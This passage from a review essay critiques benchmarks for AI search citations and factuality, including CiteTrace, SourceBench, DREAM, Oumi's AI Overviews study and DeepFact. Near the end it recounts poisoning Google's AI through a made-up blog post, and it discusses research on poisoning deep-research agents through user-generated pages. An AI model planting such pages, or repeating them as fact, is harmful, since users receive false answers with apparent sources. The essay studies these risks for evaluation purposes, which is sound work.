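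The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each citation, and the labels determined three scores from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as a failure. One score, fidelity, compares the cited sentence with the page, much as a support check does. Another, fit with the query, compares what the user wants with the purpose of the page, so a promotional page cited for a factual question scores 1 and a tutorial cited for a how-to question scores 5.

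Source suitability comes from a fixed matrix of subjects and publisher types. These are seven of its ten rows:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
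| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The judge reads the page and its URL, then chooses a subject and a publisher type, and the matrix gives the score for that combination. A forum scores 1 on law but 5 on programming, where people on sites such as Stack Overflow test one another's answers.

To check the matrix, the researchers asked 100 specialists, ten per subject, to give their own ratings for its cells. Their average ratings correlated at 0.94 with the matrix, so it reflects expert opinion about types of publisher quite well. But the specialists didn't examine the cited pages, so their ratings don't measure how often the pages in a cell are right. A medical blog scores 1 even if a cardiologist wrote it and every sentence is correct, while an official page scores 5 even if its dosage advice is outdated. The travel blog that wrongly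 listed free admission to a museum would score 3 and pass.

The matrix also uses the subject of the page, not the subject of the question. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement is safe, and the agent cites a shop's product page. The citation scores a 2 and fails if the judge classifies the page as medicine, but scores a 3 and passes if the judge classifies it as shopping. On 200 test pages for each label, the judge agreed with human annotators about 83% of the time on both subject and publisher type, so a fair number of citations probably end up in the wrong cell.

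Overall, 27.1% of citations failed on suitability. The rate was 38.3% for medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for the other subjects. Part of that difference comes from the matrix, because no source can fail on shopping and travel, everyday life, or social and professional matters. Those three subjects account for 21% of the citations. Among the remaining subjects, about 34% of citations failed.

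Only wikis, forums, blogs and social media can score 1, and only on medicine or law. The published counts include 42,703 such scores, so 23% of all graded medical and legal citations led to these kinds of pages. That share may be useful even to someone who thinks the matrix is too harsh on blogs.

About 20% of all citations failed on suitability alone. An ordinary support check would have passed most of them, so the matrix adds a lot of information.

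### Suitable sources and faithful claims

The models with the most suitable sources tended to have the worst fidelity:

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations of official bodies | Citations of blogs or social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
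| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half as many fidelity failures as Sonar, with nearly the same suitability. A model can evidently report its sources more faithfully without choosing worse ones, so the trade-off between fidelity and suitability, which Seo and colleagues say no model avoids, isn't a necessary one.

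Part of the fidelity gap could also come from how the researchers extracted the sentences. For OpenAI's models, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a claim that the citation wasn't meant to cover. For Claude, they list the "cited_text" field as the unit. The documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool* defines this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content. If the judge received that field, it was comparing the page's own words with the page, so Claude would almost always pass.

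This may not have happened. The published example from Claude Haiku is slightly longer than 150 characters and differs a little from the page, so it may be a sentence from the answer. Claude models also mostly did better than OpenAI's when Onweller and colleagues tested claims extracted from the finished reports. The fidelity gap is therefore probably real, but may be much smaller than 30 percentage points.

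One of the published examples of a GPT-5 failure looks like a mistake by the judge. The question was in what sense 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 answered that about 99.4% did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled this as fabricated, and the researchers point out that the page doesn't contain "99.4%". But the page does give estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths:

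$$
1-\frac{921{,}000}{146{,}600{,}000}\approx 0.994
$$

Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, a reader can work this out from the page, just as they can work out George Harrison's age from two dates. We can't tell from one example how common the problem is, but a judge that misses simple arithmetic will penalise models that do calculations.

Oddly, the fidelity scale also gives a passing score of 3 to a claim that the page contradicts, but a failing score of 1 to a claim that the page doesn't mention. Contradictions made up only 1.1% of citations, so counting them as failures would barely change the totals.

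The choice of sources seems to depend more on the provider than on the model. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, for example, differed by less than two percentage points on both measures. Seo and colleagues suggest that the search engine behind the model is largely responsible, which is plausible. They report that provider differences explain 96% of the variance in suitability, but this figure covers only the variance between the ten models, which is about 4% of the total across citations. Most of the variation is between citations from the same model.

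### Missing pages and affected answers

Seo and colleagues could fetch only 58.3% of the 396,670 distinct URLs. They could not fetch 68% of forum URLs, compared with 20% of news URLs. Forums often score badly on suitability, which is one reason the researchers call their failure rates lower bounds.

PDFs and office documents made up 26% of the failed URLs. Many of the missing PDFs were research papers or official reports, which would have scored well. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that leaving them out makes suitability look worse, so it is hard to tell whether the true failure rate is above or below 27.1%. The losses also varied by model. The researchers graded 81% of Claude Sonnet's citations but only 41% of those from the two Gemini models.

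The paper puts the share of users who encounter a misleading citation at up to 96% in its abstract but up to 90% in its introduction. Its tables support the higher figure, with rates from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

These are percentages of answers, not users. An answer counts if even one citation fails on any of the three measures, so answers with more citations are at a disadvantage. Claude Haiku had 5.3 graded citations per answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 12.7, and 94.0% of Gemini's answers counted. An answer with twelve excellent citations and one forum post about law counts the same as an answer in which every citation is bad.

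CiteTrace doesn't test whether the claims are true. When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that ordinary fish oil contains very little. Yet their fidelity failure rates on that question ranged from 0% to 100%. In another case, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that didn't mention them.

### Rating a page from its own text

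*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual pages instead of looking up their type. It covers 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight language models with search, Google Search, and three search tools designed for AI developers.

A language model scores each page from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and objectivity. The other five are freshness, author accountability, transparency about ownership, domain authority and layout. Each content scale counts one and a half times as much as each of the others, so factual accuracy makes up about 16% of the overall score. Layout, which includes the amount of advertising, makes up about 11%.

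The accuracy scale sounds like a test of truth. According to the published prompt, however, the judge receives only the question, the page's address, its text and the length of that text. It scores accuracy as follows:

| Score | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| 5 | Claims cite primary sources, such as government or scientific pages |
| 4 | Claims match the consensus and cite secondary sources, such as news |
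| 3 | Claims are plausible but have no evidence or links |
| 2 | The page contains fringe theories, gaps in logic or missing context |
| 1 | Claims are demonstrably false, dangerous or debunked |

The judge therefore has to rely on the page's own references and on what it learned in training. The prompt includes no instruction to open the references or search for other evidence. A page with an invented statistic and an impressive list of references could score 5, while a page with correct facts and no links would usually score 3. If a page reports last week's death toll, the judge cannot determine whether the number is right.

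The judge trusts the page because it cites other pages, but it doesn't check whether those pages are true or whether they support the claims. It therefore repeats the truthful-source assumption, this time about the page's own sources.

Two graduate students scored 45 pages by hand so that the researchers could compare the judge with people. On factual accuracy, the judge's scores differed from the students' average scores by a mean of 0.37 points. The researchers write that the difference was at most half a point on every scale, but their table lists 0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. They used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the judge's prompts, so its errors on new pages could be larger. Because the students used the same rubric as the judge, close agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubric much as they did.

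GPT-5 had the best overall score, 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and the search tool Gensee with 81.8. The other nine systems scored between 78.3 and 81.5. GPT-5's lead is consistent with its low rate of unsuitable sources in CiteTrace. Both methods reward established publishers, so their agreement is good evidence that GPT-5 tends to cite them, but much weaker evidence that its sources are more often accurate.

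One author lists GenseeAI, the company that makes Gensee, as an affiliation. Two competing search tools, Exa and Tavily, came sixth and last. The published results don't suggest that the judge favoured Gensee, but the weights helped it. If the eight scales are weighted equally, Gensee falls from third to fifth, behind GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The differences are tiny and the weights are reasonable, but someone choosing a search tool should wait for an independent comparison.

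The affiliation matters more for another of the paper's conclusions, that good search can replace a model's reasoning. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 75.99 with the Gensee search tool, and a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 75.82 with Tavily. A difference of 0.17 points out of 100 is far too small to support that conclusion.

The researchers also compared the source scores with the accuracy of nine systems' answers to HotpotQA questions. Systems whose pages scored higher for factual accuracy tended to answer more questions correctly. This is the closest the paper comes to testing its scores against truth. But the comparison used only 20 questions, and the source scores were averages over all 100. A stronger model may be better at both choosing pages and answering questions, so the correlation doesn't show that better pages caused better answers.

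*SourceBench* automatically gives government and university domains the top score for authority. The evaluation framework DREAM also rates the cited domain. Like Wikipedia's list of assessed sources, such ratings save work, but they can't distinguish a correct page from an incorrect one on the same site.

### Pages written by AI or by the public

A related approach is to look at who or what wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 distinct pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram flagged 3,056 of these pages, or about 16%. The paper also gives a share for each service, relative to all the sources it cited, including those whose text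 the researchers couldn't extract:

| Service | Share of all cited sources flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Pangram correctly identified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in one test. In another, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31% of them. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the real miss rate is uncertain. The 16% figure is still more likely to be too low than too high. Given no errors on 200 human texts, Pangram's false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would account for only about 240 of the flagged pages.

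The researchers point out that an AI-generated page isn't necessarily false. The flagged pages included some from a US government archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a language model to improve the wording of a sound study. They also included 28 pages from Factually, a site that describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and admits its accuracy isn't perfect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the claims on AI-generated pages were false, compared with 5% on other pages. If 16% of pages were AI-generated and every page made the same number of claims, 5.8% of all claims would be false, and nearly three quarters of those would be on pages that people wrote. Excluding every AI-generated page would lower the error rate only from 5.8% to 5%.

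Pages with user-written content raise a similar question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* counts how often agents cited sites such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia in answers to 176 questions. These sites made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research, 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research, and between 16.9% and 18.9% from three open systems.

The researchers deliberately chose topics where user-written pages were likely to appear, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, so the rates would probably be lower for a typical mix of questions. Users may be the best source for some of these topics. For example, someone who has just cancelled an internet contract may describe the process more honestly than the company does.

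User-written pages carry a particular risk because agents cite some of them repeatedly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Gemini Deep Research cited one YouTube video 19 times. An error in that video, which was about cancelling a contract, could have spread to many answers. But neither the share of user-written pages nor the share of AI-generated pages shows how many of those pages contain errors.

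### Judging a source by the facts it gets right

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google judged a source more directly, by its facts, and treated it as trustworthy if few of them were false. Search engines had traditionally relied on outside signals, such as the links leading to a page. The researchers applied their method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

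A program extracted the facts, and it could make mistakes. If a blog says a museum opens at nine and the program records nine as the closing time, the error came from the program. The statistical model therefore estimates extraction errors separately from errors in the source. An evaluator of search agents likewise has to distinguish pages that contain errors from pages that were misread.

An evaluator who doesn't already know which claims are true can estimate the truth of the claims and the accuracy of their sources together. The evaluator gives more weight to sources that are usually right when deciding which claims are true, then uses those decisions to re-estimate how often each source is right.

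A simplified version with yes-or-no questions shows how the weights work. Suppose a source has accuracy *a*, which is the chance that it gives the right answer. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the sources make their errors independently, each source contributes this weight, called its log-odds, to its answer:

$$
w=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}
$$

Suppose one source with an accuracy of 0.9 says that a museum opens on Mondays, and two sources with an accuracy of 0.6 say that it doesn't. The weights are:

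$$
\text{Open: } \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20
\qquad\qquad
\text{Closed: } 2\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.81
$$

The single good source outweighs the other two, even though a simple majority vote would go against it. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the museum is open. It would take six independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the good one.

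In practice, nobody knows the accuracies in advance. Suppose three websites each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Websites A and B agree on all ten, while website C disagrees with them on three. The evaluator can start by assuming that each has an accuracy of 0.8 and then proceed in steps:

1. On the seven questions where all three agree, their shared answer has a 98.5% chance of being right.
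2. On the three disputed questions, the answer from A and B has an 80% chance, and C's answer has a 20% chance.
3. Each website's new accuracy is the average chance that its answers are right. This is 0.93 for A and B, and 0.75 for C.
4. With these new accuracies, the chance that A and B are right on a disputed question rises from 80% to 98%.

The evaluator repeats the last two steps until the numbers barely change. When other sources agree with a website, its estimated accuracy rises, which gives its answers more weight.

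This calculation fails when one website copies another. If B copied its ten answers from A, then A and C are the only independent websites. They started with the same accuracy, so each should have a 50% chance of being right on the disputed questions. The method instead gives A's answers a probability close to 100%. It also gives A and B high accuracy scores, which raise the probability it assigns to their answers on every other question.

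Copying can also overturn a correct judgement about the museum. If one source with an accuracy of 0.9 disagrees with one source with an accuracy of 0.6, the better source has an 86% chance of being right. Now suppose nine more websites copy the weaker source. An evaluator who counts all ten as independent will calculate:

$$
10\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 4.05 > 2.20
$$

The weaker source's answer now appears to have an 86% chance of being right, although the copies contain no new evidence.

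To correct for this, an evaluator has to find out which sites depend on one another. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, because two sites with the same unusual misprint probably have a common source, whereas sites that agree on a museum's correct opening time may each have checked with the museum. AI-generated pages could make this harder, because a language model can reword a claim so thoroughly that the copy no longer resembles the original.

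Even when sources don't copy each other, a trust score describes a source's average record and can't show whether a particular claim is true. It is also hard to calculate for new pages and obscure subjects, since there may be few other sources to compare against.

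## Measuring truth separately from citation support

To find out whether a particular claim is true, an evaluator has to check it against something other than its cited page, such as a fresh web search or an answer key. Studies that did this in 2026 suggest that supported claims are true more often than unsupported ones, but the difference looks modest and none of the studies measured it cleanly.

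### Checking claims with a fresh search

A report can cite every page accurately and still be wrong or out of date. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, call this the "citation-alignment fallacy". Their answer is an evaluator that can search the web itself, on the principle that it needs much the same abilities as the agents it judges. One of its measures, Factuality, ignores the report's citations and works as follows:

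1. A language model picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the research question. It receives the current date so that it can interpret phrases such as "current status".
2. For each claim, it writes several neutral search queries. To check that inflation dropped to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a query containing "2%" would favour pages that agree.
3. It goes through the search results twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
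4. A judge weighs both sets of passages and labels the claim confirmed, partly confirmed, contradicted or unverifiable.

If a report has *C* confirmed, *P* partly confirmed and *X* contradicted claims, its score is:

$$
F=\frac{C+0.5P}{C+P+X}
$$

With 12 confirmed, 4 partly confirmed, 4 contradicted and 10 unverifiable claims, the score is 14/20, or 0.7. The score excludes unverifiable claims, so a report with 3 confirmed claims and 27 unverifiable ones gets a perfect score. This is a weakness because invented details often appear on no other page. For example, the made-up software setting in the catalyst experiment might well count as unverifiable instead of false.

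*DeepResearchEval* (2026) also has an agent check a report's key statements with search tools, and labels them "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". It labels a sentence "Wrong" if the sentence mixes accurate and inaccurate content, whereas DREAM can give half a point.

### Fifteen true claims and fifteen false ones

Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims to show that a support check can miss false claims. Each pair has a true version and a false version, both supported by a web page. In one pair, the true version says that the Earth is an oblate spheroid and links to Wikipedia. The false version says that the Earth is a stationary plane surrounded by an ice wall and links to a text on Project Gutenberg.

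The researchers assembled batches of 15 claims, starting with all true claims and replacing more and more of them with their false partners. They fed the claims and links directly into DREAM's Factuality measure and into FACT, the citation procedure from DeepResearch Bench. FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false, while Factuality fell almost linearly as the share of false claims rose.

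The researchers chose pages that would pass a support check, so FACT's score could only have changed if its judge had made mistakes. The experiment shows that a set of false claims can get full marks on a support check, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce such claims.

Factuality's decline is more informative because the measure could have failed, but the sample has only 15 pairs. An evaluator that catches only 80% of false claims would catch all 15 about 3.5% of the time, so even a perfect result would leave a lot of room for error. Mixing the same 15 pairs in different proportions produces a smooth curve but adds no evidence.

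The false claims are also unusually easy to recognize. Several are famous myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains or that humans lived alongside dinosaurs. Rebuttals of these are common both in language models' training data and on the web. Factuality was not run with its search turned off, so the judge may have relied partly on memory. An obscure error, such as a wrong founding date for a small museum, would be a much better test.

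Other pairs are less clear-cut than their labels. One "false" claim is that widespread adoption of electric cars *may* increase emissions because of battery mining, which is hard to refute outright. Another, from a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. Its "true" partner, with a link to the analysis firm Chainalysis, is that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of total cryptocurrency transaction volume. These could both be right, because the first figure is a share of bitcoin transactions and the second is a share of the volume of all cryptocurrencies. Here the truth label depends on which source the researchers preferred.

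Rating the cited websites wouldn't have caught all the false claims either. The page cited for the claim that cracking knuckles can cause arthritis is on the US National Institutes of Health website, and the page cited for the claim that the moon landings were staged is on *Time*'s.

### Outdated reports and poorly cited ones

A second experiment tested whether DREAM detects outdated information. The researchers chose 20 fast-changing topics, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, and had an agent write three reports on each. One report used current information from December 2025, and the other two used nothing published after the start of 2025 and the start of 2024, respectively. DREAM's agent researched each topic and wrote a checklist of facts a good report should contain, such as the current deadline for TikTok's sale.

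| Measure | Current report | Cutoff January 2025 | Cutoff January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM's checklist | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench's score for comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |

An evaluator with access to current pages clearly has a big advantage on such topics. But the checklist counts a missing fact the same as a wrong one, so it measures how up to date a report is more than how much of it is true. Two of its results were also odd, because the January 2025 reports on protein-structure prediction and on the supply of weight-loss and diabetes drugs scored higher than the current ones.

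Ben Avraham and colleagues then applied DREAM to three open research agents. "Citation integrity" in the table combines the share of claims that have a citation with the degree to which the cited pages support them:

| Agent | Factuality | Citation integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 58.2 | 4.8 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 55.1 | 1.0 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 44.6 | 15.9 |

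LangChain's agent had the best citation score but the lowest Factuality. This is not strong evidence against using citations as a guide to truth, because the agent cited a source for about three quarters of its claims, but those sources supported only 10 to 20% of the claims they were attached to. The other two agents rarely cited anything, but when they did, the sources supported about 35 to 55% of the claims. So the agent whose citations were least likely to support its claims also had the most factual errors, as one would expect if support predicts truth.

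Three agents built on different language models can't establish a pattern either way. The Factuality scores also need more testing. Human raters assessed DREAM's checklists and its questions about reasoning, but Ben Avraham and colleagues report no human check of Factuality on claims from ordinary reports. The agents' Factuality ranking stayed the same with two other judge models, which suggests that the ranking is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate.

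### Correct answers without full support

Evaluators with an answer key can check whether an answer is true without a second search. In October 2025 and February 2026, the AI start-up Oumi used one to test Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that Oumi analysed 4,326 searches each time. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark with short, fixed answers. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google changed to Gemini 3.

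Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported everything in the overview. According to The Star, 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October and 56% in February. The answers became more accurate over the same period, so anyone who checked only support would have wrongly concluded that accuracy was falling.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the company's own account, in which the comparison covers only 158 questions:

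| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%. The rise is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it, even with only 158 questions.

A change in how Google selects passages, rather than worse citations, could account for part of the rise. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all worked this way, and its judge received those passages instead of the whole pages. If the evidence was in the next paragraph, the judge would have marked the claim as unsupported.

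Correctness and support also differed in scope, because the answer key tested only the answer to the question, while the support check covered every sentence. An overview that gave the right year but added one unsupported detail counted as correct but not fully supported. Many of the answers in the middle row may therefore have had a good source for the fact the user wanted.

### The share that was wrong but supported

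The most useful figure for testing the truthful-source assumption would be the share of answers that were wrong even though their cited pages supported them, but Oumi didn't publish it. In a larger set of 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, 630 were correct and fully supported, 842 were correct but had an unsupported claim, and 137, about 9%, were incorrect. Webb doesn't report how many of the incorrect overviews were fully supported, so the share of all overviews that were both wrong and fully supported could be anywhere from 0 to about 9%.

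The closest published figures concern the 4,876 individual claims in those overviews:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| In correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
| In incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% |

About 94% of the supported claims were in correct overviews, compared with 88% of the unsupported ones, so support was only weakly associated with correctness.

The 4% in the lower left can include true claims, so it is not the share of claims that were false but supported. For example, an overview may get a museum's opening year wrong but name its city correctly, and the claim about the city would be part of the 4%. An overview graded correct can also contain a false detail that the answer key doesn't cover.

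These figures allow a rough estimate of how many overviews were incorrect but fully supported. The incorrect overviews had about three claims each, and about half of those claims were supported. If the claims were independent, one in eight incorrect overviews would be fully supported, or about 1% of all overviews. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since supported claims tend to appear together in the same overviews. For correct overviews, the same calculation predicts that 32% would be fully supported, and the actual figure was 43%.

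The newspaper's examples show that answers can go wrong in different ways. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error, in which Google misread a tourism website and named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. A good support check would catch both errors.

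The Bob Marley Museum is a harder case. It opened in May 1986, but the overview gave 1987. The overview cited three pages: a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A judge that looks for a matching sentence could therefore accept either year.

In a case outside Oumi's sample, the source fully supported a false answer. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post about winning a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches. That is fair for this one, but the same method could work for any obscure subject that few other pages cover.

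### Google's objections to the study

The Star quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a fuller reply, in which Google also criticised the use of one AI to grade another.

The complaint about wrong answers in the key matters because, at 91% accuracy, only 9% of Google's answers are marked wrong. If the key were wrong for 3% of the questions and Google answered those correctly, a third of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the key. Google prefers a corrected version of SimpleQA with about a quarter of the questions. According to Webb, Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other, so using the corrected version could change the error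 rate noticeably but would not eliminate the errors.

Google is also right that the questions are unusual. OpenAI's question writers had to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. Ortiz adds that each question had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. This selection probably makes the error rate higher than for everyday factual searches, although it also leaves out disputed and fast-changing subjects, where an overview may do worse. The 9% is therefore a poor basis for the newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The Decoder points out that the study also didn't test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

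The criticism of AI judges applies more to the support figures than to the accuracy figures, because comparing a short answer with a key is fairly easy. Oumi checked its support judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. It found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but didn't report a similar check on inaccurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges, and the version it used wasn't public, so an independent repeat of the support check would be valuable.

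### Whether grounded claims are more factual

The best evidence in favour of support as a proxy for truth comes from the September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues. They sorted claims from real conversations by where the judge found support, then had a language model rate each claim's factuality from 1 (clearly incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). These are the average ratings:

| Service | Citation directly after the claim | Another cited page | Retrieved but uncited page | No page |
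|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Unsupported claims had the lowest average on every service, though for Claude the uncertainty is so large that the difference could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared when the researchers sent identical prompts to GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3.

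Support from a retrieved page seems to matter equally whether or not the agent cites that page in the right place. ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 3.33 when the support came from a page it had retrieved but never cited, and the margins of error overlap. A benchmark that fails a claim because of a misplaced link is therefore penalising poor documentation, which is a nuisance for readers but only a weak sign that the claim is false.

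The method probably exaggerates the link between support and truth. Amani and colleagues describe the factuality judge as GPT-4o-mini with web search, although another appendix lists a different model for each company's service. A judge that searches the web may find the page the agent used, or another page with the same mistake.

Suppose an agent makes 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and 10 claims in each group are false. The judge accepts 8 of the 10 false supported claims because it finds the mistaken pages that support them. No page repeats the false unsupported claims, and the judge catches 8 of those 10. If it also accepts every true claim, it will rate 98% of the supported claims as true but only 92% of the unsupported ones, although 90% of each group is true.

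The groups may also contain different kinds of statements. The instructions for extracting claims covered opinions and predictions, which are less likely to match a web page and harder to rate as fully correct, so they could account for some of the gap.

Human ratings provide little support for the scores in the table. The researchers had people rate the factuality of 30 whole responses, not individual claims, and compared their ratings with those of a different judge. The judge came within one point of the human median 67% of the time. Two random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The annotators were usually within a point of each other, but they scored 0.005 on a stricter measure of reliability, where 0 means no better than chance. The differences in the table are too consistent to dismiss, but they reflect a language model's judgments of whether the claims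 were true.

The study also compared whole answers with and without web access, using prompts for which the model had chosen to search. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality rating from 2.81 to 3.50 and Grok 4.3's from 3.30 to 3.81. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Web access usually makes answers more accurate, but not always.

### When experts decide what is true

SimpleQA's method doesn't suit long research reports, where a claim may depend on a whole scientific literature. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tried to use specialists to build an answer key for such claims. The paper criticises citation checks for treating support from one text as support from scientific consensus, since a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the claim.

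Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident judging. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. An answer key with that accuracy would be nearly useless, because a perfect agent would appear to get about 40% of its claims wrong.

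The low score is partly due to the design. Four fifths of the test claims contained errors that the researchers had planted, some of them subtle, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification. If any rejection counted as correct, an annotator who rejected everything would have scored 80%. The specialists evidently accepted many of the planted errors, as a busy expert might when reading a fluent, plausible report.

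To improve the key, Huang and colleagues made it revisable. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with an entry, it must submit its evidence. An expert compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing entry and decides which is stronger. The fact-checker gets a score only after this decision. After four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, the key had improved, and the experts' accuracy on the test claims had reached 90.9%. The experts may have become better judges because they had concrete arguments to compare, or they may have accepted the suggestions of fact-checkers that were usually right.

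Even here, the truthful-source assumption partly remains. For the test claims labelled as true, the researchers chose narrow claims with citations, and a language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported them. The researchers took this support as good enough evidence that the claims were true, which it usually is for a specific statistic from a scientific paper.

### What each method trusts and costs

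Each of these methods replaces trust in the cited page with trust in something else. DREAM relies on the pages that its own search returns. Oumi's accuracy figures depend on SimpleQA's answers, which came from the web. Huang and colleagues rely on experts and on the evidence those experts are shown. In a closed collection with known answers, such as *DRNOISE*, the evaluator relies on the people who made the documents. These methods can be useful without providing certainty, but what each one relies on affects which errors it can find.

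| Method | What the evaluator trusts | Cost | Coverage | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | The page the agent cited | Low, often one page per claim | Claims with a readable link | An outdated page can pass |
| Fresh web search | Pages the evaluator finds | Several searches per claim | Public facts, with or without a link | Good if the search is prompt |
| Fixed answer key | The key's authors and their sources | High at first, then low | Questions with one short answer | Poor |
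| Revisable expert key | Experts and the evidence they review | Very high | Specialist claims in selected reports | Possible but slow |
| Closed collection | The collection's makers | High at first, then low | Prepared tasks only | Avoids them by keeping the documents fixed |

Of the alternatives, only a fresh search can check an ordinary report on a current subject without months of preparation, but the number of searches grows quickly. If DREAM wrote three queries for each of the 30 claims it checks per report, a benchmark with 100 reports would need 9,000 searches for every agent tested. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge the extra time and expense, and the risk that the search returns a biased selection of pages.

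Human work takes far longer. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim can take hours, and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with 101 questions and criteria written by experts, required over 2,800 hours of their time, or about 28 hours per question, though those criteria cover much more than factual accuracy.

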